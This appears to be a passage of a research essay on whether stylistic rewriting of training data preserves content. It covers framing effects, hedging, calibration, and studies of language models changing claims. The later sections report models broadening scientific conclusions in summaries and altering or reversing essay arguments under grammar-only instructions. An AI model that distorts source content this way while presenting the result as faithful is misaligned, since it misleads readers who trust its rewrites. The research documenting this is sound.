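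In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, *A* and *B*. The listener never receives the bare fact that *A*, only the fact that the speaker said "*A*", which is not equivalent to the speaker having said "*B*". This answers the objection to this distinction that a listener should learn the same from both statements because everything that follows from *A* also follows from *B*.

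McKenzie and Nelson (2003) tested the idea with cups of water in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*. In the speaker part of the study, participants chose how to describe a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. According to a blog post, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88 percent of those told the cup had previously been empty called it "half full", compared with 31 percent of those told it had been full. These figures average 59.5 percent, which matches the overall share that Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021) report in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*.

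In the part about listeners, participants read about Mary, who leaves her kitchen and returns to find that the contents of her glass have changed. She then describes the glass, and participants judged whether it had more likely been full or empty before. The table shows the share who answered "full" for each of the six descriptions, as reported in Fisher (2020), *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*.

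| Amount of water now | Mary used "full" | Mary used "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% ("a quarter full") | 94% ("three quarters empty") |
| One half | 50% ("half full") | 80% ("half empty") |
| Three quarters | 56% ("three quarters full") | 79% ("a quarter empty") |

In each row, the two descriptions fit exactly the same glass. The difference in the last row just missed statistical significance, while the other two were clear. "Empty" seems more informative because people usually describe glasses by how full they are, so a speaker who says "empty" probably has a reason for choosing that word.

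Sher and McKenzie got a similar result with dice. Participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. Among those who rolled black three times, 83 percent reported the number of black rolls if their die had one black side, compared with 36 percent if it had five. Participants tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

A speaker's choice of wording also reveals attitudes. In another of their experiments, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to describe its record in terms of successes. A rewriter aiming for a friendlier tone might change "20 of the 50 projects failed" to "30 of the 50 projects succeeded". This keeps the numbers consistent but may add a recommendation that the author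 did not intend.

Even very minor rewordings can carry information in this way. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) give as examples the choice between active and passive and the choice between "6" and "half a dozen". The passive version of the trial sentence passed the previous section's tests, but those tests compare what sentences mean and don't cover why a speaker chose one of them.

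### Bayes' rule and "half full"

Bayes' rule gives the amount that a listener should learn from a choice of words. Let $C$ be some background condition, here that the glass was previously empty, and let $w$ be the wording the speaker chose. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid w)}{P(\text{not-}C \mid w)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not-}C)} \times \frac{P(w \mid C)}{P(w \mid \text{not-}C)}$$

The left side is the odds of $C$ after hearing the wording. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often speakers use that wording when $C$ is true than when it is false.

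Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. A listener starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that the glass was previously empty. Speakers call a glass "half full" 70 percent of the time if it was empty before and 30 percent of the time if it was full. When the speaker says "half full", the listener should conclude:

$$P(\text{previously empty} \mid \text{"half full"}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7$$

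Hearing "half full" raises a listener's confidence that the glass was previously empty from 50 to 70 percent. By the same calculation, "half empty" lowers it to 30 percent. Suppose a rewriter told to sound positive changes every "half empty" to "half full". No literal claim changes, but when the original said "half empty", a reader who doesn't know about the rewriting will be 70 percent confident that the glass was previously empty, instead of 30 percent. A reader who does know will stay at 50 percent, because "half full" now appears whatever the glass held before. That reader isn't misled but loses the hint in the original wording.

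The effect is somewhat larger with the speaker figures from McKenzie and Nelson's experiment, which are 88 and 31 percent instead of 70 and 30. With these figures, "half full" should make a listener 74 percent confident that the glass was previously empty, and "half empty" 85 percent confident that it was previously full. In the listener study, 80 percent of participants drew the expected conclusion from "half empty", but only 50 percent did from "half full". These shares are not degrees of confidence, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to have relied less on "half full" than the speakers' habits would justify.

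Two wordings are information equivalent if the likelihood ratio is 1 for every condition that matters to the listener's choice. A ratio of exactly 1 is probably rare, so the premise that word choice carries information may be true of almost every rewording, but the amount of information can be tiny. Suppose authors were 1 percent more likely to write "roughly" instead of "about" when they were in a hurry than when they weren't. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the author had been rushed should raise that to about 50.2 percent after seeing "roughly".

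Readers can usually tell from two sentences alone whether they are logically equivalent. But Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects* that determining whether two descriptions are information equivalent requires empirical study of how speakers choose their words. A developer therefore cannot establish information equivalence by reading the two versions carefully.

### When the choice of words carries less information

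The cup may be an unusually favourable example for the sceptic, because the words "full" and "empty" are closely tied to filling and emptying. Pander Maat and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study that used 16 everyday scenarios, such as the proportions of healthy and unhealthy fats in supermarket products. Participants read about one of the two proportions and judged whether it had been lower or higher in an earlier year. They chose "lower" in 58 percent of cases, only a little more often than chance.

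How much a choice of words reveals also depends on the question the speaker is answering. Pander Maat and colleagues showed participants figures from two points in time and had them describe either the latest situation or the development. Those describing the latest situation tended to mention the larger group, and whether that group had grown made no consistent difference. Those describing the development mostly mentioned the group that had grown. In a report on the latest situation, then, "60 percent of students passed" is weak evidence that the pass rate has risen. The wording suggests that the writer prefers to mention the majority, but readers already know from the figure that most students passed.

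When speakers compete with listeners, their choice of wording can stop carrying information. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie paired 146 undergraduates as "messengers" and "guessers". The messenger chose one of two descriptions of an amount, and the guesser used it to guess whether the reference point, the level the messenger was comparing the amount to, was high or low. In the first 16 rounds, both players scored a point when the guess was correct. In the next 16, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. Messengers chose informative descriptions in the cooperative rounds, and guessers drew the right inferences from them. In the competitive rounds, the messengers' choices no longer depended on the reference point, and the guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different descriptions. Every pair played the rounds in this order, so practice or boredom may have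 contributed, but the result is what Bayes' rule predicts for listeners who know that the wording is unreliable.

Sometimes the wording carries information about something irrelevant to what is being described. In Japanese experiments by Honda and colleagues, which Pander Maat and colleagues also describe, participants who had just seen photographs of nearly empty glasses were more likely to call a different, half-full glass "full". Most were unaware of the influence. A listener who knew about this effect could infer something about which photographs the speaker had seen, but nothing about the history of the glass.

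Listeners also stop drawing the inference when they get both descriptions. Caamaño-Alegre cites studies in which framing effects disappeared when the text included both "75 percent" and "25 percent". A rewriter could likewise write "80 percent of patients recovered and 20 percent did not". This keeps the new wording from adding a hint, but it also removes any hint in the author's original choice.

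These findings weaken the premise about choice but do not refute it. A choice of words often carries information, but the amount varies with the topic, the question and the speaker's motives, and in some settings it is too small to measure.

### Whether all usable information is content

Experiments with ordinary readers give some support to the premise that usable information is content, because many participants treated the speaker's choice of words as part of the message. McKenzie and colleagues told participants about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80 percent of patients or as leaving 20 percent sick. A pie chart made it obvious that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half still thought it would be in a patient's best interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of description. In a second experiment, participants rated the same ground beef described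 as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. On average, those who gave different ratings considered it slightly reasonable to do so, and arguments for and against changed almost nobody's rating of the beef.

But the premise covers far more than framing. People can infer from a Scottish accent where a speaker probably grew up, from spelling mistakes that a writer may have been rushed, and from the time of an email when its author may go to bed. None of this is part of what the person said, and correcting the spelling would not normally change the email's content. On the sceptic's definition, even a word-for-word copy can differ in content from the original, since readers can draw conclusions from where they found it. The claim that no rewriting is neutral would then be true only because nothing is neutral, and it would give developers no reason to prefer one rewriting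 to another.

Philosophers have often kept the two kinds of information separate. The classical theory of semantic information, which Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed in the early 1950s, assigns the same information to all logically equivalent sentences. Sequoiah-Grayson (2006) notes in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* that Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted that a notion of psychological information could also be sensible, but did not develop one. Fisher (2020) argues in *Meaning and framing* that what "half full" suggests about the earlier state of the glass should not count as part of the sentence's meaning. The wording only makes one earlier state more probable. Fisher thinks that explaining framing effects requires distinguishing what the two sentences have in common from what a speaker conveys by choosing one of them.

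The sceptic can respond by narrowing content to information that matters to a reader's decision about the subject of the text. This excludes accents and bedtimes but includes a doctor's choice between "cured" and "remain sick". The definition is reasonable and fits reader-level neutrality well, but the argument for impossibility no longer works under it, because some rewordings change no such information. Whether a particular rewriting changes any is then an empirical question.

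A broad definition of "content" makes the sceptic's conclusion trivial, and a narrow one leaves it unproven. Under either definition, a rewriting can still be neutral at the level of claims. For example, changing "half empty" to "half full" keeps the literal claim the same.

### Equivalence for a purpose

Information equivalence is relative to a purpose, because it concerns only inferences relevant to some choice. Someone can treat "half full" and "half empty" as equivalent when checking whether another 50 millilitres will fit in a glass, but not when checking whether a guest has been drinking from it. This fits Goodman's remark that people call two terms synonymous when they are alike enough for the conversation.

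Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who made framing effects famous, eventually adopted a standard of this kind. Kahneman, quoted by McKenzie and colleagues, writes that the decision maker should look at both versions and decide whether the differences are "sufficiently consequential to justify different choices". A developer could apply the same standard to a dataset of medical answers by asking doctors whether they would advise a patient differently after reading the rewritten version. If they would not, the rewriting is neutral enough for that purpose, even if Mates's cautious philosopher might still doubt that the two versions are fully equivalent.

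This standard works less well for training data, which rarely has a single purpose. Nobody knows in advance which questions people will ask a general-purpose model, and a difference that is irrelevant to almost all of them may matter to one. The standard is much easier to apply to a narrow fine-tuning dataset, such as answers about a company's refund policy, than to a pretraining corpus. For the corpus, developers can only list the purposes they care about most and accept that the rewriting may not be neutral for others. The set of questions $Q$ in the definition of learner-level neutrality has the same function as this list.

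### Assigning styles at random

Speakers' choices of wording carry information because they depend on what the speaker is describing. A developer can remove this dependence by assigning styles at random. Suppose a coin toss determines whether each of 10,000 answers in a dataset is rewritten to be warm or formal. An answer about a dangerous drug is then exactly as likely to be warm as an answer about a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the assigned style carries no information about the item. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which descriptions are randomly assigned. Some correlation between style and subject will remain by chance, but with 10,000 answers it will usually be around 0.01.

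This is a good reply to the claim that any choice of style must carry information about the text, but the coin decides only between "warm" and "formal". The rewriter still chooses the words. If it adds more reassurance to warm answers about cancer than to warm answers about tax, its wording again depends on the subject. Random assignment can also destroy information. If the original author was formal about serious matters and casual about trivial ones, choosing the style by coin toss removes that signal.

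Readers may also draw inferences from a random choice of wording if they don't know that it was random. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 people a short report on a study that had found no gender difference in mathematics. A random half read that girls do just as well as boys, and the rest read that boys do just as well as girls. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a speaker usually puts the group that sets the standard second. Participants then judged which gender is naturally more skilled at mathematics. Among those who did not cite these statements as an influence, 77 percent chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 35 percent after reading the reverse. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51 and 29 percent.

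The word order in that experiment was random and so carried no information, but readers interpreted it as they would in everyday life. Caamaño-Alegre argues that people do this even with surveys, where there is no identifiable speaker, because they rely on how speakers typically use a description. A model trained on the whole randomised dataset is in a better position than a person who reads one report, because the dataset contains both styles for every kind of subject. But the model may also have learned from its pretraining data how people typically use these styles, and 10,000 answers may not override this.

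The remedy fails in a more basic way if the whole dataset moves to a new style. If the developer makes all 10,000 answers warm, warmth doesn't distinguish one answer from another, but it still carries information about their supposed author. In ordinary text, warm writers differ from formal ones in other ways, perhaps in how readily they disagree with people, and a model could learn those differences along with the warmth. Tossing a coin for each answer doesn't prevent this. Half of the answers would be warm, so if few of the originals were, the dataset would still become much warmer.

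A hint that is negligible in one answer can also add up over a dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that writers who avoid disagreement are 5 percent more likely than others to produce a warm answer. One warm answer then moves a reader from 50 percent to about 51 percent confidence that the writer avoids disagreement. A hundred warm answers, if they were independent evidence, would multiply the odds by $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, and raise that confidence to about 99 percent. The real effect could be much smaller, because answers from one rewriter following one prompt are far from independent and training does not literally apply Bayes' rule.

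A developer could avoid the overall shift by keeping the original proportions of warm and formal answers and only shuffling which answers get which style. That would be useful in an experiment on whether style affects learning, but it would not help a developer who wants a warmer model, since the dataset as a whole would be no warmer.

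## Hedges, boosters and the certainty a text conveys

A rewriter can keep every name, date and number in a text and still change how certain it sounds. Rewriters usually do this by adding or removing hedges such as "might" and "probably", which weaken the writer's commitment to a claim, or boosters such as "clearly" and "certainly", which strengthen it. Whether a hedge is style or content depends on whether it is part of the literal claim or only indicates how far to rely on that claim.

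Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) draws on the linguist Ken Hyland to distinguish three kinds of certainty. Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly the writer states it, and social certainty is how widely other researchers accept it. A rewriter directly changes only linguistic certainty. If the original wording matched the evidence, making it noticeably stronger or weaker breaks that match.

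### Hedges that change the claim and hedges that change the commitment

Suppose a bridge is 41 metres long. Read strictly, "The bridge is 40 metres long" is false, but "The bridge is about 40 metres long" is true. "About" is part of the propositional content because it widens the range of lengths that would make the sentence true. "Almost", "roughly" and "most" work in a similar way, and a rewriter that drops one of them changes the literal claim.

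In "I think the bridge is 40 metres long", "I think" seems to lower the speaker's commitment to a claim about the bridge without widening the range of lengths claimed. The reply "No, it's 41" suggests this reading, since it corrects the length and doesn't deny that the speaker has the thought. But the literal sentence describes the speaker's mind, and is true as long as she believes the bridge is that long. This reading is the natural one in "I think the bridge is safe, but my colleagues don't". Removing "I think" changes only the speaker's commitment on the first reading, but changes the literal claim on the second. It can mislead on both, because an engineer who reads "I think" will probably measure the bridge before ordering steel for it, and one who reads the plain statement may not.

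Some hedges express hardly any doubt. A manager who says "I think we should start" is usually just being polite. Hedging conventions also differ between languages. Thelwall cites studies that found more hedging in English than in Malay writing on education, and more in German than in Chinese articles on applied linguistics. If the German researchers were no less sure of their findings, some of their hedges were conventional, and a translator could remove those without misleading Chinese readers. This is a good reason to treat some hedges as style, but a rewriter often cannot tell a polite hedge from a sincere one because the words are the same.

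### Modals and markers of evidence

Modal verbs such as "may" and "must" can be ambiguous. "The drug may cause headaches" can mean that it gives some patients headaches, or that nobody knows yet whether it gives anyone a headache. Changing it to "The drug sometimes causes headaches" preserves the first meaning but replaces the second with a claim that the drug does cause headaches. "Must" sounds forceful but often signals an inference. Someone who sees a light in a woman's window might say "She must be at home", but after speaking to her there would say "She is at home". A rewriter that adds "must" for emphasis could therefore weaken the claim.

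Markers of evidence show where a claim comes from. If a rewriter changes "According to the nurse, the patient slept well" to "The patient slept well", the writer becomes responsible for the nurse's claim. The literal claim changes too, because the first sentence can be true even if the nurse is mistaken. Changing "The data suggest that the drug works" to "The data show that the drug works" also changes the literal claim, because only the second sentence entails that the drug works.

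### "Claimed", "said" and "pointed out"

Verbs that report what people say or know also convey how far the writer accepts it. Two of the tests for entailment and presupposition distinguish these verbs well.

| Sentence | Adding "but it was safe" | Does the negated sentence still suggest that the bridge was unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| She said that the bridge was unsafe. | Natural | No |
| She claimed that the bridge was unsafe. | Natural, and hardly a surprise | No |
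| She pointed out that the bridge was unsafe. | Odd | Usually |
| She realised that the bridge was unsafe. | Contradictory | Yes |

Linguists call verbs like "realise" factive because using one presupposes that what follows is true. "Said" and "claimed" both leave open whether it is true, but "claimed" hints that the writer doubts it.

An older study of Wikipedia shows how editors handle these words. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected edits from 7,464 articles whose neutrality had been in dispute, keeping only those that editors had explained by referring to the site's neutrality policy. In a sample of 100 edits, 43 concerned how believable a statement seemed:

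- 3 involved factive verbs.
- 11 involved verbs of assertion, such as "claim" and "point out".
- 4 involved hedges.
- 25 involved words that entail something extra, such as "murdered" in place of "killed".

The other 57 concerned one-sided or exaggerated wording, such as "liberated" in place of "captured".

Editors made some sentences sound more certain and others less. One changed "claimed" to "stated", which removed a hint of doubt, and another changed "pointed out" to "said", which removed an endorsement. One replaced "will decrease" with a phrase containing "may", while another deleted "possibly".

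These edits aim at neutrality in Wikipedia's sense of not taking sides, which can conflict with content-neutral rewriting. An editor who changes "claimed" to "stated" deliberately removes the original writer's doubt. A model told to rewrite web pages in an encyclopedic style, as in WRAP, may well make the same substitution, which would follow the style instruction but change the certainty the text conveys.

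It is also unclear whether any of these verbs is neutral in every context. Recasens and colleagues treat "say" and "state" as usually neutral, but *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists "stated", "reported" and "noted" as verbs that favour a speaker, in contrast to "claimed", "alleged" and "insisted". Both views are reasonable because the effect depends partly on the other verbs in the text. Using "stated" for every speaker favours nobody, but using it for the government and "claimed" for the opposition favours the government. A rewriter that varies its verbs for elegance could create such a contrast by accident.

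People find these cues hard to notice. Recasens and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the one word in a biased sentence that a Wikipedia editor had changed. It was right 34 percent of the time, almost as often as people were. Someone comparing a rewrite with its source has an easier task, because the changed words are visible.

### How summaries broaden scientific claims

The most detailed evidence on how models change the strength of claims comes from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full-length medical articles. Two experts checked whether the results in each text included any of three kinds of broad conclusion:

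- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without saying how many, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation to act.

Breadth affects certainty because a broader claim needs more evidence. After a good trial, researchers can be almost certain that a drug helped the patients in it, but less certain that it helps patients in general. One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of it called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients.

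The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with at least one broad conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one. In the accuracy condition, Peters and Chin-Yee also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
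| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

In the full analysis of abstracts, the output of six of the ten models was significantly more likely than the originals to contain broad conclusions. The difference was not significant for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models, but that doesn't show that they preserved the scope of the claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the original medical abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so its changes nearly balanced out. A rewriter can therefore look neutral on average while changing many individual texts.

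Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one such prompt, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the result does not show that accuracy instructions generally backfire. It does mean that developers should check the output rather than assume that an instruction like "Do not add or alter details" works.

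These rates may overstate the problem for stylistic rewriting, which doesn't have to leave things out as a summary does. But brevity cannot explain all of the broadening. When DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary about weight-loss surgery, it saved no words. Human experts who summarised the full-length medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not draw significantly more broad conclusions than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

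Many of the broadened claims still contained hedges. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The summary added a hedge but also broadened the claim by changing the past tense to the present, so a count of hedges would have wrongly suggested that the summary was more cautious than the abstract.

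Researchers also vary the strength of their claims within a paper. Thelwall had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human judgements. If the ratings are roughly right, a dataset built from abstracts sounds more certain than one built from full papers, even before anyone rewrites it.

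### The fall in hedging in machine-learning abstracts

Hedging in machine-learning abstracts has fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared papers from before and after the release, drawing on 44,946 from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Hedges such as "may", "possibly", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate", "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

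Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would also have increased assertive language, so the pattern fits language models removing caution from authors' drafts. This is plausible but far from conclusive, because authors could hedge less without using more verbs like "prove". Hedging was also falling before ChatGPT existed. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles in *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021, which its authors linked to more promotional writing.

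The comparison also leaves other explanations open. Jang and colleagues did not know which authors had used a model, and they treated the release of ChatGPT as the dividing line although people adopted it gradually. The later sample includes papers from two conferences that are missing from the earlier one. Hedging also fell within each of the two conferences that appear in both periods, so the change in conferences can't fully explain the decline. But the analysis did not control for topic, and machine-learning research changed a lot in these years.

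A rough calculation also suggests that models may not account for the whole fall. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5 percent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts contained no hedges and the rest stayed at the old rate of 1.88 per 1,000 words, the average would be $0.775 \times 1.88 \approx 1.46$, almost exactly the observed figure. At that level of use, models could account for the whole fall only if they had removed practically every hedge from the abstracts they modified. The share may have been higher at machine-learning conferences or in 2025, in which case a less extreme effect would be enough.

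### Calibration and a worked example

A model trained on texts with altered certainty may learn to state its own answers with the wrong confidence. Researchers describe this in terms of calibration. As Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, explain, a perfectly calibrated model that gives a confidence of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being correct. In symbols, for every confidence level $c$:

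$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

A common measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group $b$ by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

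Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Half of the answers include "very likely", which readers take to mean 90 percent, and 90 percent of these are right. The other half include "possibly", which readers take to mean 50 percent, and half of these are right, so the calibration error is zero. A rewriter told to sound confident then changes every hedge to "certainly". Stated confidence rises to 100 percent while accuracy stays at 70 percent, so the calibration error is now 30 percentage points.

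A more cautious rewriter might use "probably" everywhere, a word readers take to mean 70 percent. That brings the calibration error back to zero, but readers can no longer tell the reliable answers from the doubtful ones. The Brier score reflects this loss. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

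| Version | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% for half, 50% for half | 0 | 0.17 |
| "Certainly" throughout | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Probably" throughout | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and in the second version the word expressing confidence is always "certainly". A model that learned this pattern perfectly would use "certainly" for every similar question, however likely its answer was to be right. If 70 percent of its answers were right, it would have the same 30-point gap as the dataset.

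Keeping the original hedges would not guarantee a well-calibrated student model either, because the hedges reflect how reliable the original answers are, and the student may know less than whoever wrote them. If the hedges express 70 percent confidence on average, a student that copies them but is right only half of the time will be overconfident by 20 points.

### Matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty

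One remedy is to choose hedges that fit what the student itself knows. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which creates training data in five steps:

1. Sample an answer to a question from the model.
2. Split the answer into separate assertions. (The experiments skipped this step, since nearly all the answers contained only one.)
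3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion as the share of its other sampled answers that do not contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 55 to 70 percent or "certain" for more than 90 percent.
5. Join the hedged assertions into a new answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers and scored how well the certainty of its wording matched its confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score on a set of trivia questions rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of three question sets, and the range of answers it gave to repeated questions hardly changed. Training can therefore change how a model expresses certainty while leaving its answers largely intact, which suggests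 a model can learn the two fairly separately.

However, the claim that the answers stayed the same depends on whether hedges count as part of the answer, and at least at the low end of the scale they have to. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the fine-tuned model replied that it was "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley. The evaluation gave credit for any response that contained the correct name, so it would have counted a response as right even if it called the correct person unlikely. In about 54 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses to the trivia questions, the hedge was "impossible" or "almost impossible", which, read literally, rejects the name given. A procedure that removes hedges before comparing two models' answers would treat "It is certain that she directed it" and "It is impossible that she directed it" as the same answer.

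Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot stop a model from being confidently wrong. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high confidence by their measure, so the method trains it to word that answer as certain.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, addressed this by checking the model's consistency against the correct answers. For example, if the answers that a model gave in 9 out of 10 samples were right only 60 percent of the time, the training data would pair them with a confidence of about 0.6. After GPT-4.1-mini was fine-tuned this way, its calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.05 on a test of academic knowledge and from 0.75 to 0.04 on school mathematics, while its accuracy did not change significantly.

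They also trained the model on the raw consistency scores, which were too high. The calibration errors were then 0.31 and 0.37, so the model had picked up much of the overconfidence in its training data. It could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones about equally well. A rewriter that makes every hedged claim sound a little more certain might similarly raise the certainty a model expresses without changing which claims it expresses more confidently than others. The comparison is indirect because these models learned to state numbers, not to use words like "probably".

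Models also transfer what they learn about confidence imperfectly from one area to another. Training on academic, mathematical and trivia questions reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.18 on questions about common misconceptions. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a model trained to rate its confidence in single answers did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Developers therefore can't safely assume that changing the certainty of their training data will affect only the subjects the data covers, or affect all subjects alike.

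### How consistently models use words for uncertainty

Removing a hedge loses less information if the hedge was unreliable, and models' hedges often are. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong et al., 2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used a phrase such as "fairly certain". Within one set of questions, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of accuracy, and predictions based on the phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points. Across sets, the average error rose to 18 points. The ranking of the phrases by reliability also varied between sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

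Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 mostly newer models on 11 datasets. They compared each phrase with the model's consistency across repeated answers, not with its accuracy. A model could therefore use "perhaps" differently from people and still do well, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. But the confidence behind a phrase shifted between tasks, and different phrases corresponded to similar levels.

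The order of the phrases looked much more stable in this study, with correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, much of the consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and less from the choice of hedge.

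Models also respond inconsistently to hedges and boosters. Kissling and colleagues inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements and measured how confidently models of up to 12 billion parameters chose the true statement over false alternatives. "Possibly" usually reduced overconfidence, but so did "certainly" in two instruction-tuned models.

These findings imply that some changes to hedges in model-written answers matter more than others. Replacing "I think" with "probably" may lose little, because many models don't use the two phrases consistently enough for the difference to mean much. Deleting both loses more, because whether an answer is hedged is a more reliable signal than which hedge it uses. Texts by careful human authors need more protection, because a scientist who writes "suggests" in one sentence and "shows" in the next has often chosen each word to match the evidence.

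## What language models change when told to change only the style

A rewriter can keep every hedge and still change what a text claims. Language models have reversed a comparison while correcting an essay's grammar, and have altered false statements that the prompt asked them to copy exactly. A more careful rewriter would avoid many such changes, but some follow from the style the developer asked for.

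### Student essays revised by language models

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how people and language models revise the same essays. They used 86 drafts in which university students argued for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them after an expert gave feedback. The team gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's feedback, under five kinds of instruction:

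- general: "Revise the essay"
- minimal: "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count"
- grammar: "Revise this essay for grammar"
- completion: finish the essay from its first paragraph
- expansion: add more detail and depth.

The last two prompts call for new content, and none of the five forbids changing the argument. The "minimal" label is misleading because that prompt calls for a complete rewrite of about the same length. The grammar prompt comes closest to an instruction to leave the content alone.

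Even grammar edits changed what some essays argued. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which counts against the conclusion. The edit also made the conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps", and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

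GPT-5-mini made subtler changes to an essay by a strong opponent of the technology. The student wrote that trials in several places were "proving" that the cars create more danger than the convenience is worth. After the grammar edit, the trials only "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. The student had also predicted that the cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. The model limited this prediction to "the near term" and added a recommendation to continue testing the cars.

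General edits could introduce new facts. Another essay opened with a crash on a slippery road that injured friends of the student's roommate. GPT-5-mini called the road "icy" and blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment and a lapse of attention. The student had mentioned tiredness, distraction and alcohol only as things that affect driving in general.

The students' own revisions also changed the content. The student who wrote the crash essay weighed both sides in the first draft but argued against the cars in the second. These revisions show how people improve an argument, so they are not a standard for judging whether a rewrite preserves its content.

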